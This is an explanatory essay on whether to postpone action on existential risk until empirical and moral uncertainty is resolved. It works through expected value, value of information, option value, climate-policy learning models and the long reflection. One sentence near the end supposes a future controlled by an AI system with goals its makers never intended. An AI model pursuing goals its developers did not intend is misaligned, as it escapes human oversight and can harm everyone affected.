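# Can we wait to resolve empirical and moral uncertainty before acting on the long-term future?

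## The two uncertainties and three kinds of waiting

Governments, foundations and individuals can spend money and effort today to make it less likely that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects, for example by tracking asteroids or strengthening health systems against pandemics. It is hard to decide whether they should, because nobody knows how the long-term future would go if humanity survived, and philosophers disagree about how to value it. A natural response is to wait until at least one of these questions is clearer. Whether this makes sense depends on what waiting involves and what one hopes to learn from it.

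### Existential risk and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts these risks into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity could go extinct early. It could survive but stagnate, never coming near the most advanced technology that is feasible. It could reach that level in a dismal and irreparable way. Or it could reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had looked into it, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement.

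It is not true by definition that preventing an existential catastrophe is good. Bostrom counts every early extinction as an existential catastrophe, including cases that would be relatively benign on some theories of value. Other philosophers have proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Preventing one is then automatically good, but we must find out whether extinction is such an event. The definition remains unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves finds at least two faults in the simplest candidate, which equates existential catastrophe with human extinction.

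The standard tool for choosing under uncertainty is expected value, which is the average of the values an option might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Probability here means the confidence a reasonable person would have on the present evidence. In this sense, as Bostrom notes, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether there is a lion inside.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, show how large the expected value of reducing extinction risk can be. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to live, or ten billion per century for a million years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then has an expected value of 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or a million lives. The calculation assumes that future lives are clearly good on average, which is an empirical claim, and that value is the sum of well-being, which is a moral one.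 If either assumption is wrong, the same reduction in risk could be worth much less, or could even do harm.

### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing how to value them

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts that matter, such as how likely a catastrophe is or what future lives will be like. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Siebe Rozendal's master's thesis in philosophy, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), also considers the quality of those lives. It describes each possible future with four numbers: how many lives are better than having no experience at all, how good those lives are on average, how many are worse than no experience, and how bad those are on average. On this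 scheme, empirical uncertainty means not knowing which set of four numbers will prove true.

Moral uncertainty means not knowing how to value an outcome even when all the facts about it are known. William MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), uses climate change to distinguish the empirical question of how much warming will harm future generations from the moral question of how much their interests count against those of people alive now. In Bostrom's example, we know for certain that an event will reduce biodiversity and that this will affect no human and no other being whose interests count. We may still be unsure whether the event is bad, because it is unclear whether biodiversity has value for its own sake, and further measurement would not settle that.

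Much of the moral dispute about the long-term future is over how to weigh creating good lives against preventing bad ones. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in sum, so adding good lives improves it. Asymmetric views give more weight to preventing bad lives or suffering than to creating good lives. Many people share an intuition of this kind, that it is wrong to create a child whose life will be torment but not wrong to decline to create a happy one.

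Rozendal describes a future about which the two sides disagree. It contains 10²¹ good lives with an average well-being of +1,000, and half as many bad lives with an average of −1,000. The asymmetric view in the example gives a good life one tenth the weight of an equally bad one. Extinction has a value of zero.

| | Good lives | Bad lives | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +1.0 × 10²⁴ | −0.5 × 10²⁴ | +0.5 × 10²⁴ |
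| Asymmetric view | +0.1 × 10²⁴ | −0.5 × 10²⁴ | −0.4 × 10²⁴ |

The facts are the same in both rows, but extinction would be an immense loss on the total view and better than this future on the asymmetric view. The figures are not forecasts, and a unit in one row may not equal a unit in the other, but the opposite signs are enough to show that the views disagree about whether extinction would be worse. This disagreement doesn't require an unusual future, since it arises whenever the total of good well-being is more than one but less than ten times the total of bad.

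Not everyone drawn to an asymmetry must favour extinction. A well-known version, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a bad life makes an outcome worse, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. People often infer that human survival must be bad, since there will always be some miserable lives and the happy ones cannot make up for them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this does not follow. Start with one person at a well-being of 5, and add two people at 1 each. Both have good lives, so the outcome is no worse than before. Now change the newcomers' well-being to −1 and 5. The same people exist, one has lost 2 and the other has gained 4, so this is plausibly an improvement. The final outcome is then not worse than the first, even though it includes a life not worth living. This argument would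 not persuade someone who holds the weighted view in the table, on which the sum is negative, so people who accept an asymmetry still disagree with one another about extinction.

Both uncertainties can go into one calculation. A common proposal is to rate each option by its expected choice-worthiness: how strongly each moral theory favours it, averaged by one's confidence in the theories. Rozendal applies the same idea to whole futures and calls the result expected moral value:

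EMV = Σⱼ Σᵢ V_i(F_j) × Cr(T_i) × Cr(F_j)

Here F_j is a possible future, T_i is a moral theory and V_i(F_j) is the value of that future according to that theory. Cr stands for credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Evidence about the world changes Cr(F_j). Moral information, meaning any argument, experience or intuition that should change one's confidence in a basic moral claim, changes Cr(T_i). Progress on one can leave the other unchanged. Someone certain that the future in the table was coming would still not know whether to welcome it, and someone convinced of the total view would still have to guess the four numbers. "Wait until we know" is therefore at least two proposals, and one might be reasonable even if the other is hopeless.

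### Three kinds of waiting

People also mean different things by waiting. One kind is taking no action on existential risk until the uncertainty is resolved. For example, a finance ministry might receive a proposal to search for the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that finding nearly all of them would cost at most $1.2 billion, and a chance of about 1 in 150 million that one hits the Earth in the next hundred years. The ministry could reply that it will consider the proposal once someone has shown that humanity's future is worth protecting. Until then it would spend nothing, and the risk would stay the same.

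A different policy is to hold off only on irreversible steps, so that people keep their present options open while they continue to learn. The clearest irreversible step is extinction. Another is lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can influence the long-term future by shaping what gets locked in, as well as by reducing existential risk. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but was in fact dismal, so there is a case for not wishing yet. The most ambitious form of this policy is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from existential risk, works out what is of value before taking irreversible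 steps.

The remaining kind of waiting is to save or study first, investing money or effort now to act better later. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could pay for research into which measures work. It could also set up a sovereign wealth fund with a long-term mission, to be spent when a good enough opportunity arose.

An argument for one of these policies doesn't necessarily support another, and may count against it. The usual reason to delay irreversible steps is option value (economists call it quasi-option value), the extra worth of a choice that can be revised later, when one expects to learn more. Extinction can't be revised, so a person who cares about option value has a reason to pay for the asteroid search today. The ministry also claims to be waiting, but it does not pay for the search.

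Protecting humanity's survival can also conflict with keeping its options open. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of an argument by MacAskill and Assadi that it published, describes a choice between the status quo, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and a strong world government that would reduce the risk to zero but lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. If a free future is worth 1, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government 0.95. On these numbers, the world government is the worse choice even though it prevents extinction, and it is also the choice that cannot be undone.

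Saving is a separate kind of waiting. A fund can grow for a century while its owners do nothing to prevent a catastrophe or a lock-in. If either happens, there may be nobody left who is free to spend the money well. Someone who doubts that research will ever resolve these questions has little reason to study them before acting, but may still support the asteroid search on a best guess from present evidence.

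Ignorance alone does not favour waiting. Philosophers call us clueless when we have no adequate grounds to judge whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) applies this idea to the net value of the long-term future, and finds that a strong form of cluelessness makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. A donor who accepted this would have a reason to give to those charities now rather than wait.

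The debate over waiting grew out of arguments for keeping options open. Bostrom argued that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill argued in *Normative Uncertainty* that even people who suspect extinction would be good should want to prevent it in the near term, because survivors can still reconsider. Rozendal replied that none of the usual ways of avoiding the uncertainty works. Rozendal argued that later people wise and able enough to prevent a bad future would seldom be facing one, that the missing knowledge will not arrive soon, and that doing nothing is itself a choice that some moral theories favour and others condemn. This reply applies less strongly to studying first. Rozendal grants that better information would be extremely valuable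 once acquired, but doubts that trying to acquire it is worth nearly as much, and leaves open whether research or direct risk reduction is the better use of effort.

### What a case for waiting has to show

These arguments turn on a handful of conditions, which any case for waiting has to meet.

1. There is something decision-relevant to learn. An answer is worth waiting for only if it could change what one does. Measures against nuclear war or pandemics may be an example where it would not. Rozendal argues that such measures also prevent catastrophes that fall short of extinction, and that these would probably make the future worse for the survivors. If so, the measures could be right on the total view and the asymmetric view alike, and there is no need to settle that dispute before taking them.

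2. People can learn it in time. In one of Rozendal's thought experiments, you have an hour to decide whether to end all sentient life. You decline, on the slender ground that future agents are more likely to aim at happiness than at suffering. Thirty years later scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to create than happiness does, and your decision turns out to have been a terrible mistake. The discovery would have changed your mind, but it came decades too late.

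3. The choice survives the wait. Interim risk is the chance that a catastrophe removes the choice while one is waiting. A lock-in can remove it too, even if everyone lives through it.

4. Later people can and will act on the answer. Bostrom lists what they would need: much better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to coordinate across the world, more technology and resources, and values that have not become corrupted along the way. Greaves and MacAskill attach a similar proviso to their research proposal, which pays off only if later governments or philanthropists take note of the results.

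5. The wait costs less than it gains. The gain is the value of information, meaning the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. The cost includes the interim risk and whatever good one could have done in the meantime.

Waiting brings a gain only if the answer matters, it comes in time, the choice is still open, and the answer reaches people who will use it. Moderate doubts about each condition can therefore make the gain unlikely. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all four will hold about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Whether or not the answer comes, whoever waits gives up the good they could have done in the meantime.

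## When postponing a decision pays

In simple cases one can calculate whether a wait gains more than it costs. The gain is the value of information: the expected value of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected value of the best choice now. As a formula:

VOI = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EV(a | Eₖ) − maxₐ EV(a)

Here a is an option and Eₖ is a possible finding. P(Eₖ) is the probability of that finding, and EV(a | Eₖ) is the option's expected value given that finding. The part before the minus sign is the average value of the best option for each finding, weighted by probability. The part after it is the value of the option that looks best today.

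### The ice-cream seller's forecast

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the formula with Jonny, who has fifty ice-cream cones and makes $1 profit on each one he sells. He can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will sell every cone if the day is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Reserving the stall therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. Staying at home is worth nothing, so on his present evidence he should reserve the stall.

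Suppose a weather service can tell him for certain whether it will rain tomorrow. If the forecast is sun, he reserves the stall and makes $40, and if it is rain, he stays at home. Before he hears the forecast, this plan has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20. That is $5 more than he can expect without the forecast, so he should be willing to pay up to $5 for it. The whole gain comes from rainy days, when the forecast saves him the $10 for the stall, because on sunny days he would have reserved it anyway.

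A forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth half as much as a perfect one. After a forecast of sun, the stall has an expected value of 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $10 = $35. After a forecast of rain, Jonny still does best to stay at home. Each forecast is equally likely, so the plan has an expected value of $17.50, which is $2.50 more than he could expect without a forecast.

The forecast's value reaches zero well before its accuracy falls to that of a coin toss. At 80 per cent accuracy, the stall has an expected value of zero after a forecast of rain (0.2 × $40 − 0.8 × $10), so Jonny loses nothing by reserving it anyway. At 75 per cent, he should reserve it whatever the forecast. The forecast would still improve his beliefs about the weather, but information is worth nothing if it cannot change the choice. Similarly, we could learn a good deal from research on the long-term future,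 but it would not be worth waiting for if its results were too weak to change the choice we would make today.

Higher stakes raise the value of information in proportion. If every sum in the example were ten times larger, a perfect forecast would be worth $50. Higher stakes also multiply what we lose if the opportunity disappears while we wait, so having the whole future at stake does not by itself favor waiting.

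The formula applies to moral information as well as to facts about the weather. MacAskill and colleagues use it, for example, to work out how much a charitable foundation should pay to learn whether the welfare of hens matters.

### When free evidence helps, and when it can hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

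The proof compares choosing now with looking at the evidence first. Someone who chooses now must pick one option to cover every answer the evidence might have given, while someone who looks first can pick the best option for each answer, even if that is the same option every time. Averaged over the possible answers, the value of these choices is at least as high as that of the best single option, and it is higher whenever some possible answer would change the choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. If it can set a separate tax regime for each state, it will do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country.

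As Ahmed and Salow point out, evidence is "free" only if getting it takes no time or money and means giving up no opportunities. The theorem therefore supports reading a report that is already on the desk, but it does not show that anyone should wait ten years for the report. The theorem also assumes that the person revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to some cases in which the evidence is uncertain.

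Another condition is that gathering information must not change the facts that success depends on. Suppose Jonny's forecast is perfect and free, but rival sellers notice him asking for it and guess that the stalls are worth having. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they take the last stall before he gets back, his expected gain is 0.7 × $20 = $14, less than the $15 he could expect from reserving the stall at once. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that when someone gathers information, other people's responses can make everyone worse off. Knowledge can also spoil the thing being chosen, as in the example in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* of a reader who may find out who the villain is before deciding whether to read a crime novel.

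Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. From a glance you can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two beside it. If the true position is odd, two of those three are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even. You would then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on even, and you would lose. If the true position is even, you make the opposite mistake. Without looking, you would think odd and even equally likely and turn down both bets. You cannot correct for the error, because you cannot tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of what you learn from a glance, but if it is, free evidence can mislead you in a way you can foresee but cannot correct for.

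Good's proof also assumes that a person can assign a single probability to each possibility. Many philosophers think a reasonable person may instead have imprecise credences, or ranges of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show what can then go wrong. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white in total, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

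Before you know which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Once you know, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold no black marbles or only black ones, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value would then refuse the bet and get nothing. If they foresaw this, they would pay almost 1 not to learn which urn it was. Bradley and Steele doubt that this could be money well spent. They favour a more permissive rule, under which one may avoid free evidence but never has to. Someone whose credences about the long-term future are imprecise therefore can't rely on Good's theorem to show that they must learn more before acting.

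Good's theorem is about uncertainty over facts and assumes that a person's values are settled. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for people who are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and are ready to fight over it. After some reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives each of them what matters most. London and Mohseni assume that the value a person now places on an option equals the value they expect, on average, to place on it after reflection. If the person also thinks that reflection might reveal better and worse versions of an option, they can expect to gain by reflecting before they choose. The calculation leaves out any losses from delay, so it supports reflecting first when waiting loses nothing, just as Good's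 theorem supports gathering evidence when doing so loses nothing.

### The option to wait

Waiting has another advantage when one option is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, showed that keeping such a choice open has a value that ordinary cost–benefit calculations leave out. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model for a tract of wild land that its owners can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and the owners will know more about the future benefits by the later decision.

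Suppose that developing a valley is worth 18. Leaving it wild is worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability, perhaps depending on whether a plant that grows there has medical uses. Biologists will know the answer within a year. Delaying development by a year would reduce its value to 16.

| Choice | If the wild valley is worth 0 | If it is worth 30 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 18 | 18 | 18 |
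| Commit to preserving it | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 16 (develop) | 30 (preserve) | 23 |

If the owners compared only the two commitments, they would develop the valley, because 18 is more than 15. Waiting is better than either, because they get 30 if the plant is valuable, and if it isn't, they can still develop the valley and lose only 2 from the delay.

Economists measure the advantage of waiting in slightly different ways. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the gain from learning, given that nobody develops the valley this year. Without the news, the owners would develop it next year and get 16. With the news, they can expect 23, so the option value is 7. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost–benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 23 − 18 = 5. The difference of 2 is what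 the owners would lose by developing the valley next year instead of now.

Waiting has an advantage only if the owners learn something in the meantime. If the biologists had nothing to report after a year, the owners would get 16 instead of 18. Unreliable news may not be enough either. If the biologists' verdict is right with probability q, waiting is worth 15q + 8, which exceeds 18 only when q is more than two-thirds. The right to postpone an irreversible investment is likewise valuable to a firm only because the firm expects to learn. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed such investments, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that their concept of option value is formally equivalent to the one used in environmental economics.

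Option value can matter even when development looks much better than preservation. Fisher and Hanemann analysed a partly hypothetical case about a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat would lead to a useful new crop, and estimated the expected future benefits at $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

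There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of a year's chance to learn more came to over 75 per cent of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

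Now suppose that a landslide might destroy the valley's value for both building and wildlife within the year, but that an owner who develops now gets the full 18 either way. If the probability of a landslide is p, waiting is worth 23 × (1 − p), which is less than 18 when p is greater than 5/23, or about 22 per cent. In general, if acting now is worth A and the best choice after learning is worth W, net of the cost of delay, waiting is better only when p is less than 1 − A/W.

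Whether waiting is better also depends on what the disaster destroys. If a fire killed the plant but left the land fit for building, the owners would still have 16, and waiting would be the better choice as long as the risk of fire was below about 71 per cent. Human extinction resembles the landslide, because it would leave nobody to make a choice.

Owners who want to wait can also try to make waiting safer. With a 30 per cent risk of a landslide, waiting is worth only 16.1, and they should develop now. If they could cut the risk to 5 per cent by stabilising the slope, waiting would be worth 21.85 before the cost of the work, so they should be willing to pay up to 3.85 for it. They would then postpone the irreversible step, but they would have to start protecting the valley at once. Waiting without protecting it would be the worst of these plans.

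### Does expected learning justify delay on climate change?

Policy-makers have faced a similar question about greenhouse gas emissions. The damage from climate change is uncertain and scientists will know more later, so many people have concluded that governments should wait for better evidence before making expensive cuts. Whether the valley example supports them depends on which step they regard as irreversible.

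Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that emitting it is effectively permanent. If emitting is like developing the valley, the option to learn is a reason to emit less now. But money spent on cutting emissions, for example by building a wind farm, is also hard to recover, so the same reasoning favours delaying that investment. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, analyse the two irreversibilities together, along with the cost of adjusting later if the first decision turns out to be wrong. In their model, early action is better if the option value of avoiding emissions plus the expected cost of having cut too little is greater than the option value of postponing investment plus the expected cost of having cut too much.

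In the 1990s the economists Charles Kolstad, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph argued that the irreversibility of emissions mattered less than that of investment, which favoured a policy of "wait and see". Bretteville and Aaheim report several replies. One was that equipment in Kolstad's model lasted forever, and that the conclusion reversed if equipment wore out even slowly. Another was that damage in the model never became bad enough for anyone to want emissions below zero, so being unable to take emissions back made no difference. Later models still gave conflicting results. Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain found that the irreversibility of investment had the larger effect, mainly because the stock of greenhouse gases changes little in ten years. Asbjørn Torvanger found the opposite. His model used three periods and let the chance of irreversible climate change depend on emissions.

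Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, asked when the prospect of learning should change what we do today. He compared two cases in which governments set emissions now and again later. In one, they find out how severe the damage will be before the later decision, and in the other they learn nothing. He proved that the best policy today is the same in both cases unless today's emissions change the marginal cost of later emissions (the cost of emitting one more unit).

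To see why, let x₁ be today's emissions, x₂ later emissions and θ the unknown severity of the damage. Suppose the later cost has two separate parts, f(x₁, θ) + g(x₂, θ). Governments should take the later harm from today's emissions, f, into account now, but that harm doesn't affect which x₂ is best. Learning θ will help them choose x₂, but expecting to learn it gives them no reason to change x₁.

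When the decisions do interact, expecting to learn can be a reason to cut either more or less now. Suppose most of the evidence points to mild damage, with a small chance of severe damage. Governments will badly regret not having cut more if they later learn that the damage is severe, but will have little to regret if they learn that it is mild, since they planned for roughly that. Expecting to learn is then a reason to cut more now, which Webster calls the "precautionary" case. If severe damage is likely instead, with a small chance of mild damage, the larger regret would be having spent too much on cuts. Expecting to learn is then a reason to cut less now, which Webster calls the "sunk cost" case.

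Webster then ran the comparison with an MIT model of the world economy and climate. Industrialised countries chose one limit on emissions growth for 2010–2019 and another for 2020–2100, without knowing how sensitive the climate was, how fast the oceans absorbed heat and carbon, or how costly the damage would be. Learning was likely to change the later limit. There was an 80 per cent chance that governments would learn the damage was milder than expected and allow more emissions, and a 14 per cent chance that they would learn it was worse and allow less. Yet the best policy for the first decade was to impose no limits, with or without learning. Webster's damage estimates explain why no limits were best, but not why learning made no difference. Even when he varied the probability of high damage from 0 to 100 per cent, the best first-decade policy was the same with and without learning.

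He found a difference only when he assumed an 85 per cent chance of a highly sensitive climate, an 85 per cent chance of slow oceans, and a 95 to 97.5 per cent chance of high damage costs. These figures were far from expert opinion at the time, and within that narrow range the prospect of learning justified tighter limits.

Webster traced the result to weak links between periods in the model. He thought the actual links might be stronger, so he did not conclude that learning is irrelevant to real climate policy. For example, strict limits today might encourage inventions that make later cuts cheaper. When he added a strong effect of this kind, learning changed the best policy for the first decade, tightening limits when expected damage was moderate and loosening them when it was high. He suggested that most arguments for delay really rest on the beliefs that damage will be small and cuts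 expensive, which would favour delay even if nobody expected to learn anything.

People sometimes have to act in order to learn, but Fisher and Hanemann assume that research will reveal the value of the wild land whether or not anyone develops it. According to *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, even climate sceptics should reduce emissions, because seeing how the climate responds would help to settle what causes warming. Raising emissions could be just as informative, but nobody could undo the increase afterwards. Research also does not always narrow the range of possibilities. Bretteville and Aaheim note that the range of warming projected by the UN's climate panel was wider in 2001 than in 1995, although the underlying science had improved.

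*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed new theoretical models and simulations and reported a clear consensus that "the prospect of learning does not support the postponement of emissions reductions today". Webster was one of its seventeen authors, and so were Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, whose earlier work had lent support to waiting. The conclusion doesn't settle how large the cuts should be, which depends on the expected costs and damage, but it does mean that expecting to know more later is not in itself a reason to do less now.

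### The best case for learning first

"Learn, then act" is still a good rule when acting is expensive and hard to undo, what we learn could easily show that acting would be a mistake, we will learn it soon, and little can go wrong before then.

Defending the Earth against large asteroids is a good example of a decision worth postponing. A government could build a spacecraft now to deflect one, or it could first fund a search for the asteroids that astronomers have not yet tracked. A large impact in the next century is so unlikely that a spacecraft built now would almost certainly have nothing to deflect, and its designers would not know what size of object or which orbit to prepare for. They would learn both from a search. The risk of an impact during a few years of searching is tiny, so the government would lose almost nothing by waiting. The case for waiting would be weaker if astronomers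 were likely to spot a dangerous asteroid too late for anyone to build the spacecraft.

The rule applies more strongly to steps that would bind everyone permanently, such as creating the authoritarian world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. If people might later discover that such a government was a mistake, they have a strong reason not to create it while they can keep the risk of extinction low by other means.

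But waiting to learn more helps only if someone is doing the research, and the finance ministry that would not fund the asteroid search did not make sure of that.

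## Leaving the judgement on human survival to later generations

The best argument for delaying irreversible steps concerns human extinction. If humanity survives, later people can still conclude that it should not go on, or should go on very differently, but extinction would leave nobody to reconsider. So even someone who suspects that the world would be better off without us seems to have a reason to keep us alive for now and leave the judgement to people who know more.

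### The case for keeping the choice open

In Bostrom's version of the argument, it is valuable to preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it because we are unsure of our ultimate aims. Bostrom wanted to ensure a future humanity "with great powers and a propensity to use them wisely", and applied the argument to every kind of existential catastrophe. Rozendal applies it only to extinction, where it is easiest to test.

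MacAskill makes a similar case in *Normative Uncertainty*. The stakes are very high, because humanity could last for millions of years. Extinction, unlike survival, is irreversible. If moral thinking keeps improving as it has in the past, people a few centuries from now should be better placed to judge whether extinction would be bad.

The claim about moral progress has some historical support. In their introduction to the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) give the example of Immanuel Kant. Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that illegitimate children should have fewer legal protections. If Kant could be so wrong about things that now seem obvious, we are probably making comparable mistakes that later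 people may notice.

MacAskill's thesis also contains a simple model. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident that creating new people is bad and 20 per cent confident that it is good. Someone might lean this way because they think preventing bad things matters more than promoting good ones, as the philosophers G. E. Moore and Thomas Hurka have argued. Each new life has a value of either plus or minus one unit, but we don't know which. If humanity lasts another two million years with ten billion lives per century, there will be 2 × 10¹⁴ future people. Suppose also that 300 years of research would tell us for certain whether new lives are good or bad, and that we would then act on the answer.

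| Policy | If new lives are bad (80%) | If new lives are good (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue whatever we learn | −2 × 10¹⁴ | +2 × 10¹⁴ | −1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Research for 300 years, then decide | −3 × 10¹⁰ | +2 × 10¹⁴ | about +4 × 10¹³ |

If we had to choose once and for all today, extinction would be better than continuing. But waiting is better than either. It has an 80 per cent chance of adding 300 years' worth of bad lives, an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰, and a 20 per cent chance of adding the whole long future of good lives, an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³. The gain is more than 1,600 times the loss. On these assumptions, waiting would be the better choice even for someone who was 99.98 per cent sure that new lives are bad.

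MacAskill says that the argument for leaving this judgement to later generations holds even if moral philosophy never delivers certainty. The people who will live in the next few centuries are about 0.02 per cent of all the people whose existence is at stake, and the chance that we change our minds in that time is surely larger, perhaps 1 per cent or more.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that research reverses our verdict, and that even then it leaves us only 60 per cent confident that new lives are good. Continuing would then have an expected value of 0.2 × 2 × 10¹⁴, or 4 × 10¹³, and a 1 per cent chance of that is worth 4 × 10¹¹. On our present credences, the expected loss from the lives added during the research is 0.6 × 3 × 10¹⁰, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰. The gain is still more than twenty times the loss. The risk of a catastrophe during the 300 years would reduce the gain, and moral research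 might achieve even less than this, but the gain would still exceed the loss if the two together cut it by 95 per cent.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a plan for civilisation based on this argument. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill describes a world that has reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero and has far greater intelligence and scientific knowledge than ours. Perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, rather than settling other star systems or committing themselves to one way of building a civilisation. MacAskill suggests that people who disagree about the ideal future could all support this goal.

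The philosopher Toby Ord gives the idea a similar role in his book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security?* explains that his strategy has three phases: humanity reduces existential risk and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then works to achieve its potential. Low risk has to come before reflection because even a small yearly risk makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

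Proposals for the length of the reflection vary widely. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill on another occasion.

MacAskill's extinction model can be used to estimate how much the length of the reflection matters. About 100 million people are born each year in the model, so 10,000 years of reflection would add 10¹² lives. If there is an 80 per cent chance that those lives are bad, the expected loss is 8 × 10¹¹, one fiftieth of the expected gain. Waiting becomes worse than immediate extinction when the reflection lasts more than about 500,000 years. A million years would be half of humanity's future in this model, but a tenth of 1 per cent or less of the future MacAskill had in mind, in which civilisation might last for billions of years.

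### Bad futures and the people who would have to stop them

All of this assumes that later people will act on what they learn. Even if they discover that the future is going to be terrible, they might not stop it.

Leaving the decision to later generations is worthwhile only if they would decide better than we would. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that later generations would do so in the cases that matter most. They put the question in terms of settling space, because nearly all the people who might ever live would live in futures where that happens. Later generations might have better values, a better understanding of what settling space would be like, or a greater willingness to act on moral reasons.

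Modest progress may not be enough for later people to hold back from settling space. They might have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate so well that no group anywhere set out on its own. A society that failed at either would probably go ahead, even if it was wiser than ours.

A society that met all these conditions would probably not need the option. People with good values, sound judgement and little selfishness would probably settle space in a fairly good way if they did it at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI system with goals its makers never intended. Those agents would make worse decisions than we would, so we gain nothing by keeping the choice open for them.

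Rozendal makes the same point by asking whether a future humanity is able to change course and whether it is motivated to. Ability includes both the physical means and the capacity to coordinate. Motivation means that people would want to change course if the future looked bad. Rozendal draws one table to show where option value lies and another to show where to expect a bad future. Put together, they look roughly like this:

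| | Motivated to change course | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Able to change course | Option value, but the future is probably good already | No option value; powerful and unwise people may do great harm |
| Unable to change course | No option value; people see the problem but cannot act together | No option value; a bad course goes uncorrected |

Option value appears in only one of the four cells, the one where we should least expect a terrible future. The bad futures people worry about mostly come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or uncoordinated.

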